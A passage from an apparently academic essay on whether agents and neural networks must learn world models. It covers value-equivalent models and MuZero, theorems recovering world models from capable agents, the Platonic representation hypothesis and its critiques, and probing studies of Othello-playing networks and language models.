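The condition leaves a lot of freedom even in this small room. Four states and two actions make eight combinations. Each combination needs three numbers to give the probabilities of the next state, since the fourth follows from the others, for a total of 24. Getting the robot's position right fixes one number per combination and leaves 16 free.

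Adding functions to V removes this freedom. One such function is 1 when the wallpaper is blue and 0 when it is yellow. When the robot moves from the door in a blue room, the true update for this function is 0 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.2, but the model gives 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding a policy or function can shrink the class of value-equivalent models but never enlarge it, and that with enough of them, only the true model is left. In the room, two policies (always stay and always move) and four independent functions are enough to determine all 24 numbers.

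Engineers may want to aim for much less than a complete model of the environment, because a model with limited capacity has to leave something out. In tests by Grimm and colleagues on small tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, value-equivalent models generally led to better policies than models trained in the ordinary way to predict transitions, especially when capacity was limited.

Most functions are not the value function of any policy, so a planner does not need to get them all right. A sequel, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), requires only that the model give each policy its correct value function. Several different models can meet this requirement even if it covers every possible policy. For example, if a game gives no reward after the player loses, every policy is worth 0 from that point on, so a model can predict any closing animation and still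 qualify. Grimm and colleagues also prove that the best policy in any of these models is also a best policy in the real environment.

They also give a general version of the wallpaper case. If some feature of the environment makes no difference to the value of any policy in Π, a model can represent that feature as behaving in any way at all. This applies to the robot's policies that respond only to position, but not to a policy of staying while the wallpaper is blue and moving while it is yellow, because the value of that policy depends on how often the colour changes. The robot never needs such a policy to collect its reward at the window, so being wrong about the wallpaper doesn't reduce its reward.

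### What happens when the reward changes

The mistake causes problems if the robot's owner starts rewarding it for blue wallpaper. Suppose the robot is by the window and the wallpaper is yellow.

| What earns a reward of 1 per step | Plan | True value | Value according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being at the window | Stay | 2 | 2 |
| Being at the window | Keep moving back and forth | 1.33 | 1.33 |
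| Blue wallpaper | Stay | 0 | 0 |
| Blue wallpaper | Move until the wallpaper turns blue, then stay | 0.75 | 0 |

The model predicts that no plan will turn the wallpaper blue, so the robot has no reason to move. Telling it about the new reward doesn't help, because it lacks information about the room.

It is less clear whether the model misrepresented the wallpaper before the reward changed. Someone who takes the model as a description of the whole room will say that it was false all along. On Shea's theory, a state's content has to help explain how the system performs its task, and nothing about colour helped to explain how the robot reached the window. The part of the model that stood for "blue" to an engineer may therefore have had no content for the robot, much as the length of a line on the Underground map asserts nothing about distance. Once the robot has the task of keeping the wallpaper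 blue, a false prediction about colour explains its failure. (Whether a reward is a need of the robot's own is a separate question.)

### MuZero

The standard example of a value-equivalent model is the one in MuZero, a program DeepMind published in 2020. MuZero matched the superhuman play of its predecessor, AlphaZero, at Go, chess and shogi, but searched with a learned model instead of the real rules of the game, which AlphaZero had used.

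MuZero's first network encodes its observations as a list of numbers, its internal state. A second network takes this state and a possible action, and produces the next internal state and a predicted reward. A third network estimates the value of each internal state and suggests which actions to try. MuZero uses all three to search through possible sequences of actions, then chooses a move.

To train the program, engineers take a stretch of real play and run the model through the same actions for K steps. Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, write the training loss, the quantity that training reduces, as a sum over these steps:

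loss = Σₖ (reward error + value error + policy error)

The reward error compares predicted rewards with real ones. The value error compares each predicted value with the real rewards over the next few steps plus an estimate of later rewards. The policy error compares the suggested actions with those the search tried most often.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that MuZero has no loss on the internal states themselves. The state that the model reaches after three imagined moves doesn't have to match the one it would form on seeing the real position after those moves, and MuZero doesn't have to reconstruct the board or the screen. The loss therefore allows the internal state to picture the scene but doesn't require it. In chess, the positions of the pieces affect who will win, so a model that predicts the winner well has to reflect a good deal about the board. In a video game, the model can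 ignore scenery that doesn't affect the reward.

A loss designed for value equivalence may not achieve it. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the models' predicted rewards with the rewards from the real environments.

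The predictions were very accurate a step or two ahead but got worse over longer sequences, even when the agent followed its own policy. They also got worse as the actions became less like the agent's usual ones. In the two control tasks, models from early in training gave very inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same agents learned later. An agent can't find a better policy by planning if its model doesn't predict that the policy will do better.

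He and colleagues also let the agents search without the network that suggests actions. They estimated the results of each plan by running the model forward with random actions. This worked to some extent for the pole but failed completely for the spacecraft and Breakout. When they restored the suggestions, the search stayed closer to familiar actions, where the model was more accurate.

These results show that MuZero's model depended on the actions the agent usually took as well as on its reward. They don't show that a model trained to predict the whole scene would have done better, because such a model also learns from the actions the agent took and might do just as badly on unfamiliar ones. He and colleagues expect scene-predicting models to generalise better when data are scarce, because each observation gives them more to learn from, but they leave this for others to test.

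### Agents that cope with changed environments

The theorems on the other side derive what an agent must have learned from what it can do. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision and has one fixed measure of success, its utility. The decision affects the utility but not the other variables in the environment. Someone may change any of those variables, or choose at random between several changes. The agent knows which change or mixture of changes applies, but cannot practise first.

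An agent's choices can reveal what it has learned. Suppose an agent can't see the weather, and should take an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 0.5. An experimenter says that she will make it rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is p, the total chance is q + (1 − q)p. If a perfect agent starts taking the umbrella when q passes 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p is 0.2. The agent never stated this probability, but it could not have switched at the right point without information about the weather.

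Richens and Everitt extend this method to networks of causes. They prove that, for almost all decision problems of this kind, the best decisions under every mixture of changes determine which variables cause which, and how strongly. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best, the recovered model may miss weak causal links, and its error grows roughly in proportion to the shortfall. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a new treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

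The result covers only variables that influence the agent's utility, so the robot that earns its reward at the window could pass every test of this kind without learning anything about wallpaper. But the model must include all the causes of success or failure, even those the agent never observes directly. An agent can therefore need a detailed model to pursue a single goal in many altered environments.

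### Agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and that the probabilities of moving between them under each action don't change over time. The agent can see which state it is in and can reach any state from any other. It has at least two actions and doesn't choose at random. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or choices between such sequences. They also assume that, for every goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

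To extract a model from such an agent, a researcher offers it choices that work like bets. Suppose she wants to know how likely moving from the window in a blue room is to turn the wallpaper yellow. The robot must return to that starting point and move ten times. If its first action is to stay, it succeeds if the wallpaper turns yellow on at most k of the ten tries. If its first action is to move, it succeeds if the wallpaper turns yellow on more than k of them.

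The true probability is 0.6, so the chance of at most five changes is 37 per cent, and the chance of at most six is 62 per cent. A perfect agent will bet on "more than k" when k is 5 and on "at most k" when k is 6. The researcher sees the agent switch bets when k reaches 6 and estimates the probability as 6/10. She only needs to know the agent's goal and its first action.

For an imperfect agent the switch may come a little early or late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate P̂ of a probability P is at most

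√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.6 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.02 for goals of 1,001 steps. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have learned an accurate model if it meets the condition for long enough goals. But the error can be large relative to a very small probability, so an agent doesn't have to learn much about rare events.

The theorem has an exception for agents that pursue only immediate goals. If the robot in the blue room is aiming for yellow wallpaper at the next step, it should move, whether the chance of a change is 0.6 or 0.1. It needs to represent which action is better, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect at such goals but has no competence beyond them, no procedure can extract even a rough estimate of the probabilities from its choices.

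They also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The recovered models were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues direct their result against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent can do without an internal one. O'Regan and Noë said much the same about vision. The theorem is a good reply if Brooks meant that an agent with many long-term goals can succeed without information about what its actions will lead to. But it doesn't show that the agent consults an internal model when it plans, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. The robot's choices taken together determine the figure of 0.6, but no single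 state inside the robot has to represent it. To find such a state, researchers would have to look inside the network and test what it uses.

### Chance, hidden states and average performance

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) proves a similar result for agents that sometimes choose at random, provided that δ is below ½, and shows that a far smaller set of goals is enough for agents that never do.

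His result holds even if the agent can't see which state it is in. Suppose the robot has a black-and-white camera that can't distinguish blue from yellow. It can still bet on how often the wallpaper will change, and to bet well it must have learned the probability, even though it will never find out whether it won. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals are about the real states of the room. If they were only about what the camera shows, a perfect agent would not need to know anything about colour. Under the theorem, then, an agent must model the world beyond its senses only when its success depends on that world.

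In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) drops the requirement that the agent do well on every goal and requires only that it do well on average. This is more realistic, but the guarantee is weaker. If the agent falls short of the best possible success rate by 10 per cent on average, one version of his bound on the average error is 0.15 plus terms that shrink as the goals get longer. Nayebi also proves that an agent that sees only part of its environment needs memory. If two histories lead to the same current observation but make different futures likely, and the agent's tasks depend on the difference, its memory has to distinguish them.

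### How the results fit together

The robot that ignores wallpaper doesn't contradict these theorems, because it would bet badly on colour and so doesn't meet their conditions. The theorems also don't show that its model is inadequate. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. Dalla Riva's analysis of evolved perceivers likewise implies that an animal need not make distinctions that its tasks never test.

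In both lines of work, the more varied an agent's goals are, the less its model can be specialised for one purpose. In the 2020 analysis, adding policies and functions rules out false models until only the true one remains. In the 2025 theorem, the recovered probabilities must get closer to the true ones as the goals about every state get longer. The robot can be wrong about the wallpaper if it cares only about the window. If it wants yellow wallpaper at the next step, it has to know which action may change the colour. If it has to choose between long plans that depend on colour, it needs the figure of 0.6.

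Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more causal knowledge to cope with new environments than to cope with new goals. Suppose the room also has a lamp whose color always matches the wallpaper. A robot can achieve any goal in the undisturbed room without knowing whether the lamp controls the wallpaper's color or the wallpaper controls the lamp's, but it needs to know this if someone repaints the lamp.

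Even the most demanding of these theorems does not require an agent to have a description from no point of view. Each theorem assumes a fixed list of states or variables, and an agent can satisfy the theorem without drawing any distinction that the list omits. If the list for the room leaves out the wallpaper pattern, a perfect agent can ignore the pattern too. For what is on the list, though, the probability of a colour change is the same for every robot that moves in the same way, whatever its goal. Like the models of evolution, these results therefore support selective dependence but not constitutive dependence.

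Real agents also have limited capacity and experience, so engineers still have to decide what to leave out. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, an October 2026 survey, describes models as representing different parts of the world at different levels of detail, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions. A household robot may need to know how cups fall and doors open, but it can probably ignore the pattern on the wallpaper unless a task depends on it.

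## Whether neural networks converge on one representation of reality

A robot with enough long-term goals has to learn how its surroundings change, and another robot with different goals would learn the same probabilities. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a bolder claim about neural networks in general. They think networks represent their inputs in increasingly similar ways as they get larger and train on more data and tasks, and that these networks are approaching "a shared statistical model of reality".

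The Platonic representation hypothesis takes its name from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Huh and colleagues compare photographs and sentences to those shadows because both come from the same world, and they argue that a network that learns enough from either should recover the same structure. If they are right, this convergence is the best evidence from machine learning for a neutral picture, because networks with different designs, training and inputs would all form the same representation.

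"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect neural networks to converge on one representation. Few representations are good for many tasks, so each added task leaves fewer to choose from. (Berke and colleagues made a similar argument about animals with many goals.) Larger networks are also more likely to be able to form the best representation, if there is one. Finally, training tends to find simple solutions, so two large networks that fit the same data are unlikely to fit it in needlessly different ways.

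### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers compare two networks by the relations among their embeddings, because the embeddings themselves can't be compared number by number. Embeddings are lists of numbers that may differ in length between networks, and even the same network trained twice from different random starting points will give the word "cat" different numbers. Huh and colleagues find each input's k nearest neighbours in both networks, calculate the fraction of neighbours the two networks share, and average this over all the inputs.

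Suppose that a language network reads four captions, a vision network sees the four matching pictures, and k is 1.

| Item | Nearest neighbour in the language network | Nearest neighbour in the vision network | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | Orange | Tennis ball | 0 |
| Orange | Lemon | Lemon | 1 |
| Tennis ball | Racket | Lemon | 0 |
| Racket | Tennis ball | Tennis ball | 1 |

The score is 2/4, or 0.5. Networks with unrelated representations would score 1/3 on average, because each item has three possible neighbours. The score does not depend on how close the neighbours are.

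Huh and colleagues first applied this measure to 78 vision networks, using 1,000 photographs of places and ten neighbours for each. They also tested every network on 19 image-classification tasks. The networks that did well on more tasks were more alike, while the weaker ones varied more. However, 49 of the 78 networks had the same small design and training method and differed only in the images they learned from, many of which were synthetic. Some of the variety among the weak networks may therefore come from their unusual training data.

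The comparison between vision and language is more impressive, because the two kinds of network never received the same kind of input. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours for the captions matched a vision model's nearest neighbours for the pictures. The top score was 0.16 out of 1, whereas two unrelated sets of embeddings would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. Even the best-matched networks therefore shared fewer than two neighbours in ten on average, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or real disagreement. The main language models in the comparison all date from 2022 and 2023, so it is unclear how far the trend has continued.

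### Why similarity might follow what occurs together

Huh and colleagues also argue mathematically that some contrastive learners must converge. These learners train by distinguishing related pairs of observations from unrelated ones.

1. The world is a series of separate events, and a sensor turns each event into an observation, such as a picture or a sentence.
2. The learner receives pairs of observations. Some pairs come from moments close together, and the others are random. The learner has to tell which kind each pair is.
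3. Observations a and b turn up in a nearby pair with probability P(a, b), and in a random pair with probability P(a)P(b). If both kinds of pair are equally common, the odds that a given pair is a nearby one are P(a, b) / P(a)P(b).
4. The learner bases its answer on the similarity of its two embeddings, f(a) · f(b), which it gets by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. With enough data and capacity, and if the world is smooth enough for embeddings to express the answer, training leads to

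f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / P(a)P(b) ] + a constant

5. If every event produces its own distinct observation, the probabilities for observations are the same as those for events. Learners with different sensors therefore arrive at the same similarities.

The logarithm in step 4 is called pointwise mutual information. It is positive for things that occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative for things that occur together less often.

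Step 5 assumes that no sensor loses information. Suppose a lamp is red a quarter of the time, green a quarter of the time and white the rest, and two cameras photograph it every minute. The colour camera distinguishes all three colours, but the greyscale camera records red and green as the same grey.

| First and second photograph | How often this happens | How often it would happen by chance | Ratio | Logarithm |
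|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, then white (colour camera) | 5% | 12.5% | 0.4 | −0.92 |
| Green, then white (colour camera) | 15% | 12.5% | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| Grey, then white (greyscale camera) | 20% | 25% | 0.8 | −0.22 |

A learner with the colour camera puts white close to green and far from red. A learner with the greyscale camera merges red and green, so it has a single similarity between white and the merged colour, which matches neither of the colour learner's two values. Even with more photographs, a thousand learners with greyscale cameras would all converge on −0.22, and we could learn nothing from their agreement about the two colours they had merged.

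Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof strictly holds only for sensors that lose no information. They suggest that when information is lost, two networks will converge only as far as the information they share allows. A picture can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example, and a short caption leaves out most of a picture. Consistent with this suggestion, longer and more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models in a preliminary test.

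The argument also describes the world as a list of events without an observer, so it gives no reason to expect that the networks will come to share egocentric content, such as where the camera is.

### Similarity by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike than smaller ones when they aren't. The problem is worst for measures that use the similarities between all pairs of inputs, near and far. The most common of these is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. Two sets of random embeddings get a CKA above 0, and the score rises as the number of entries in each embedding grows relative to the number of inputs. In the comparison of vision with language, some embeddings had eight times as many entries as there were inputs.

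Depth adds to the problem. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers usually try every pair and report the best score. A 12-layer network and a 32-layer network give 384 pairs, and the more pairs there are, the higher the best score will usually be by chance alone.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer go with their pictures. They then repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they find the threshold that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed and treat it as the new zero:

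corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Anything below the threshold counts as 0. If the threshold were 0.02, for instance, a score of 0.16 would become 0.14.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. Chance has little effect on this measure because its baseline depends on the number of neighbours and inputs, not on the length of the embeddings. The networks placed the same inputs near each other, but at different distances.

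Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. This refines the Platonic hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because Huh and colleagues based their main results on nearest neighbours, and those results still hold.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected in September that the contrast between local and global measures was unfair, because nearest-neighbour measures depend only on which items are related, whereas CKA also depends on how similar they are. For a global measure that compares only which items are linked, the paper used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the fraction of links that two networks' trees share.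 After correction, all 204 pairs of networks shared more links than chance would predict, and larger models generally shared more.

They then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or link if the distance involved differed between the networks. A fairly strict version of this rule left 5.8 per cent of the local score and 5.5 per cent of the global score. Some drop in the scores was inevitable, as You and colleagues note, but the advantage of larger models also shrank as the rule got stricter.

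The tree test is not fully independent of the nearest-neighbour test, because the tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the example of the lemon and the tennis ball, the vision network's tree consists entirely of such links. This overlap may explain why the two tests' scores had a correlation of 0.968. Even so, both studies support the conclusion that networks are increasingly alike in which things they group together, but much less alike in how similar they represent those things to be.

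The co-occurrence argument implies more than this, namely that all the similarities should match, apart from a constant. They may fall short of this because real captions lose information and most of these networks were not contrastive learners. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer another explanation in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. In their model, an embedding is roughly a weighted sum of directions that stand for the object's attributes, plus noise. Different networks encode the same attributes for an object, but with different weights and directions. Objects that share many attributes are therefore close together in every good network, though the exact distances vary.

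Attributes extracted from the embeddings often matched better across vision and language than the original embeddings did. The representations of language models and text-embedding models were also more similar for common words than for rare ones, which suggests that lack of data causes some of the remaining differences.

This model would explain the lemon as well. Both networks may represent it as round, yellow and edible, with the vision network giving more weight to its colour and the language network to its edibility. If so, the networks share a set of attributes, but the weight given to each attribute depends on training, which is a kind of selective dependence.

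### Similar inputs, different answers

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (May 2026) asked whether language models that represent problems alike also reason alike. They gave 14 models from eight families 800 problems on science, mathematics, common sense and common misconceptions, and added two larger models as a check. They divided each model's layers at the first point where a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly.

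| What they compared across the 14 models | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Problems that at most 4 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 models solved | 0.830 |
| Layers before the dividing point | 0.875 |
| Layers after it | 0.274 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |
| The same designs before any training | 0.864 |

The models were more alike on the problems they failed, except in mathematics, where the pattern reversed. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways.

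A probe trained on one model could also predict whether another would answer correctly, but with only 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common result. The models made little use of this shared information. When Usama and Chang removed it, between 1.5 and 5.5 per cent of answers changed, depending on which problems they used.

These figures mostly rely on CKA without Gröger and colleagues' correction, and the hard and easy sets had only about 200 problems each, so chance similarity is a serious concern. But agreement was also higher on hard problems (0.645 against 0.584) and among untrained models (0.592 against 0.435) under a nearest-neighbour measure, and chance contributes little to scores that high.

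The similarity between untrained models' representations is the result hardest to reconcile with the Platonic hypothesis, because those models had learned nothing about reality. Their representations were probably similar because texts that look alike on the surface stay alike as they pass through similar networks. This can't explain the match between vision and language models, since a photograph and its caption share no surface features. A score of 0.16 between a vision model and a language model is therefore better evidence for the hypothesis than a score of 0.8 between two language models.

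In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (August 2026), Li, Ma and colleagues tested world models that had learned five simulated tasks, including moving through a maze, pushing a block and handling a rope. Each model had a ready-made vision network, which the researchers kept fixed, and a new six-layer predictor that learned how actions would change the scene. The vision networks were DINOv2 (in four sizes), SigLIP, MAE and ResNet. ResNet has an older design, while the others are transformers, like most language models.

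Li and colleagues compared all the predictors with the one built on the smallest DINOv2. Agreement usually fell at first, as the predictors transformed what they received from the vision networks, and then often rose with training. The predictors built on SigLIP and MAE gained the most. The one built on ResNet stayed far from the others. Poor task performance doesn't fully explain that distance, because the ResNet predictor succeeded in the maze more often than those built on the three larger versions of DINOv2. Agreement did not keep growing when training continued.

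Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, and trained only small adapters to connect them. In the maze, these hybrids succeeded in 72 to 90 per cent of trials. In a harder task that involved getting past a wall, they succeeded in 0 to 64 per cent, with the zero occurring when MAE supplied the first half and SigLIP the second. Li and colleagues suggest that an adapter can translate between two predictors but can't supply information that the first one never learned.

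*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also links similarity between language models to design, reporting that a model's architecture family predicted its CKA similarity to other models better than its maker or training data did. The nearest-neighbour measure did not separate the families, so this evidence is weaker.

### What the shared structure is about

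Landau and Keren object that similarity between networks cannot settle what either of them represents. Even a perfect similarity score of 1 would leave Fodor's disjunction problem unsolved. If both networks respond to a dimly lit horse as they do to a dog, they could be making the same mistake, or both could have a state that means "dog or horse".

They distinguish two readings of the hypothesis. On the weaker reading, networks converge on the statistics of whatever produces their data. On the stronger reading, they discover the structure of reality, much as some philosophers think successful scientific theories do. Landau and Keren think the evidence fits a still weaker claim, that models trained on large data sets develop similar useful structures. To support the stronger reading, researchers would have to identify which internal states carry content, show what other parts of the network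 do with them, and explain the network's successes and failures by whether those states are correct.

This objection is sound about what the measurements can prove on their own, but convergence could still be useful evidence once a theory such as Shea's has settled what the states are about. If two networks with different histories both had states with the function of tracking salinity, and those states agreed across a thousand pools, the agreement would be some reason to trust both. Landau and Keren also take Gröger and colleagues' findings as a practical example of their worry. The connection is loose, because Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance resemblance between networks, and a resemblance that isn't due to chance still doesn't settle what the networks' states mean.

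### One world or one set of makers

Networks might also converge because people made both the networks and all the data they learn from. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that embeddings of text, images and sound share a structure, but attribute it to human experience. Things that occur together in people's lives, such as mountains and trails, also occur together in what people write and photograph, so networks learn the same pattern from text and images.

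One of their examples is the dragon. The English word "dragon", the Portuguese word "dragão" and pictures of dragons are all close to serpents and monsters in their respective embeddings, even though dragons don't exist. Huh and colleagues could rightly reply that stories about dragons are real and have real statistics, but then part of what the networks converge on is human culture.

Instruments also reflect human needs. Ordinary cameras record the wavelengths that people can see, and image compression discards details that people seldom notice. This affects a colour study that Huh and colleagues use to support their argument. They estimated similarities between colours from how often the colours appeared near each other in small photographs, and compared these with a language model's embeddings of 20 colour words. Both produced roughly the arrangement that people perceive, with similar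 colours close together. But the camera's three colour channels suit human eyes, and people with those eyes chose the words. As Giere's comparison of people with birds suggests, a sensor with a fourth channel might have produced a different arrangement. The result is therefore as consistent with a shared human source as with a shared world.

The two explanations are compatible up to a point, because the world partly shapes human experience. People who learned London's geography only from the Underground map would agree more as they studied it. They would be right about the order of the stations, but many would make the same mistakes about distance. An observer could not tell from their agreement alone which of their shared beliefs were true.

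To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary the world and the human choices independently. Ramidi and Scharp suggest simulated worlds in which the experimenter knows all the underlying factors, as well as comparisons across cultures and species. A simulation could support two complementary tests, both comparing the trained networks on the same scenes.

| What differs between the networks | Result if the world causes the agreement | Result if shared methods and choices cause it |
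|---|---|---|
| Sensors, tasks and designs, with the same world | They still agree about whatever all the sensors can detect | Agreement falls to near chance |
| The world, with the same sensors, tasks and designs | Agreement falls | Agreement remains high |

The experimenter could also check what the networks converged on against the known facts of the simulation, which nobody can do with photographs from the internet. If the simulated harbour lamp had a fourth, ultraviolet colour, networks with suitable sensors should learn to distinguish it even though humans couldn't.

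Existing studies cover only parts of this design. The untrained models in Usama and Chang's study resemble an extreme version of the second test, and their agreement shows that design and input can produce considerable similarity without learning. Li and colleagues came closer to the first test, since their networks learned the same simulated worlds from different starting points. But those networks all learned the same tasks from ordinary images, with predictors of the same design, and the one unusual vision network was the only one that failed to converge.

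Williams wanted his absolute conception to be one that investigators very unlike human beings could reach. Networks with unfamiliar sensors and tasks would be a modest substitute for such investigators. Even if these networks agreed, they might agree only on distinctions that mattered for their tasks, and Dalla Riva's analysis of evolved perceivers gives no reason to expect more. They would then share an accurate picture, but only of the part of the world that mattered for their tasks.

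## What the internal states of language models are about

When a language model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", the internal state that produced the answer might be about a city, or only about which word usually follows those five. It might also be about Poland as people describe it, including their mistakes.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can learn the form of language but not its meaning. Iwan Williams retells their thought experiment in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025). Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in one speaker's place. It may answer convincingly, but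 it has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts.

This argument is hard to test on English because nobody can list everything that English text is about. In a board game, the position can stand in for the world, and an experimenter can describe that position completely.

### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A written record of a game names only the tile played at each turn, so a reader has to apply the rules to work out who holds which tile.

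In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network to continue such records with legal moves. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games. Neither received the rules or a picture of the board. After training on random games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when Li and colleagues removed from the training data all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

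They then trained probes to read the state of each tile (black, white or empty) from the network's internal activity. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activity, misclassified more than 20 per cent of tiles. A probe with an extra layer misclassified only 1.7 per cent at best, compared with a quarter when the network was untrained.

Because of the extra layer, the probe itself may have computed the board from simpler information in the network, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Li and colleagues also adjusted the network's activity until the probe classified one tile as the other colour, then let the network continue. If the network used this information, it should predict moves that were legal on the edited board. They counted each illegal move it predicted and each legal move it missed as an error.

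| Edited position | Average errors without the intervention | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Could occur in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Could not occur in any legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The second row is especially convincing because no game in the training data could have contained an impossible position.

These results refute the general claim that a system can't learn about a situation from sequences of symbols alone. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found similar board features in seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. But the moves of an Othello game, together with the rules, determine the whole position, while English text leaves out most of the world and describes some of it incorrectly.

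### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to read the board. They trained linear probes to classify each tile as the current player's ("mine"), the opponent's ("yours") or empty.

| Method of predicting each tile | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always guess the tile's most common state at that point in a game | 61.8% |
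| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Probe with an extra layer for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra shows why the labels matter. For an occupied tile, let m be 1 if it is mine and −1 if it is yours. Let p be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's, and let c be 1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Then

c = m × p

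Suppose the network stores m and p separately. A linear probe can combine them only as am + bp + d, where a, b and d are fixed numbers. When m and p are both 1 or both −1, the answer should be 1, and adding the equations for these two cases gives d = 1. When m and p differ, the answer should be −1, and adding the equations for those two cases gives d = −1. Since d can't be both, a linear probe can't recover the colour, although a probe with an extra layer can.

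The new labels also made intervention easier. Nanda and colleagues could change a tile from yours to mine by adding a multiple of the "mine" direction to the network's activity. This averaged 0.10 errors, about the same as the earlier method. The result largely removes the doubt that the probe, rather than the network, had worked out the board, since a linear probe is too simple to do that.

Othello's rules are the same for both sides, which explains why the network would store the board this way. A network that uses "mine" and "yours" needs to learn the rules only once, instead of separately for black and white. Nanda and colleagues admit that the format looks sensible in hindsight, and warn researchers against "projecting our preconceptions" when they choose what to look for.

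This network is not one of the players. It predicts the moves of both sides, so a disc that is "mine" at one turn is "yours" at the next, even if it hasn't been flipped. The content is relative to the current point in the game, much as "now" is relative to a time. That makes it egocentric in the sense used here, but it doesn't involve a self, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate it into black and white without loss. It also doesn't support constitutive dependence, because the moves and the rules determine who holds each tile, whatever the network does.

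### How much a probe score means

A probe can also score well because the input already gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with two others. The floor is the score that a predictor can get from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from the whole input. The network's share of the room between them is

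(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small networks that combined the results of several scientific studies. To weight the studies correctly, a network had to infer how much their true effects differed. The probe predicted the total weight, and the baseline used only the studies' reported sampling errors.

| Data | Floor | Probe score | Ceiling | Share of the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
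| Like the training data | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Unlike the training data | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The probe's score fell sharply on unfamiliar data because the data contained less information about the target. The network still captured about the same share of the available information, so the lower score doesn't mean its representation had got worse.

Garg then revisited four influential studies that claimed language models represent geography, the Othello board, truth and the demographics of their users. Some of the claims held up against a baseline computed from the input text, but the text itself largely explained others. This baseline matters because a state that only repeats information from the prompt is weak evidence that the model represents anything beyond the text.

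### Whether the model hangs together

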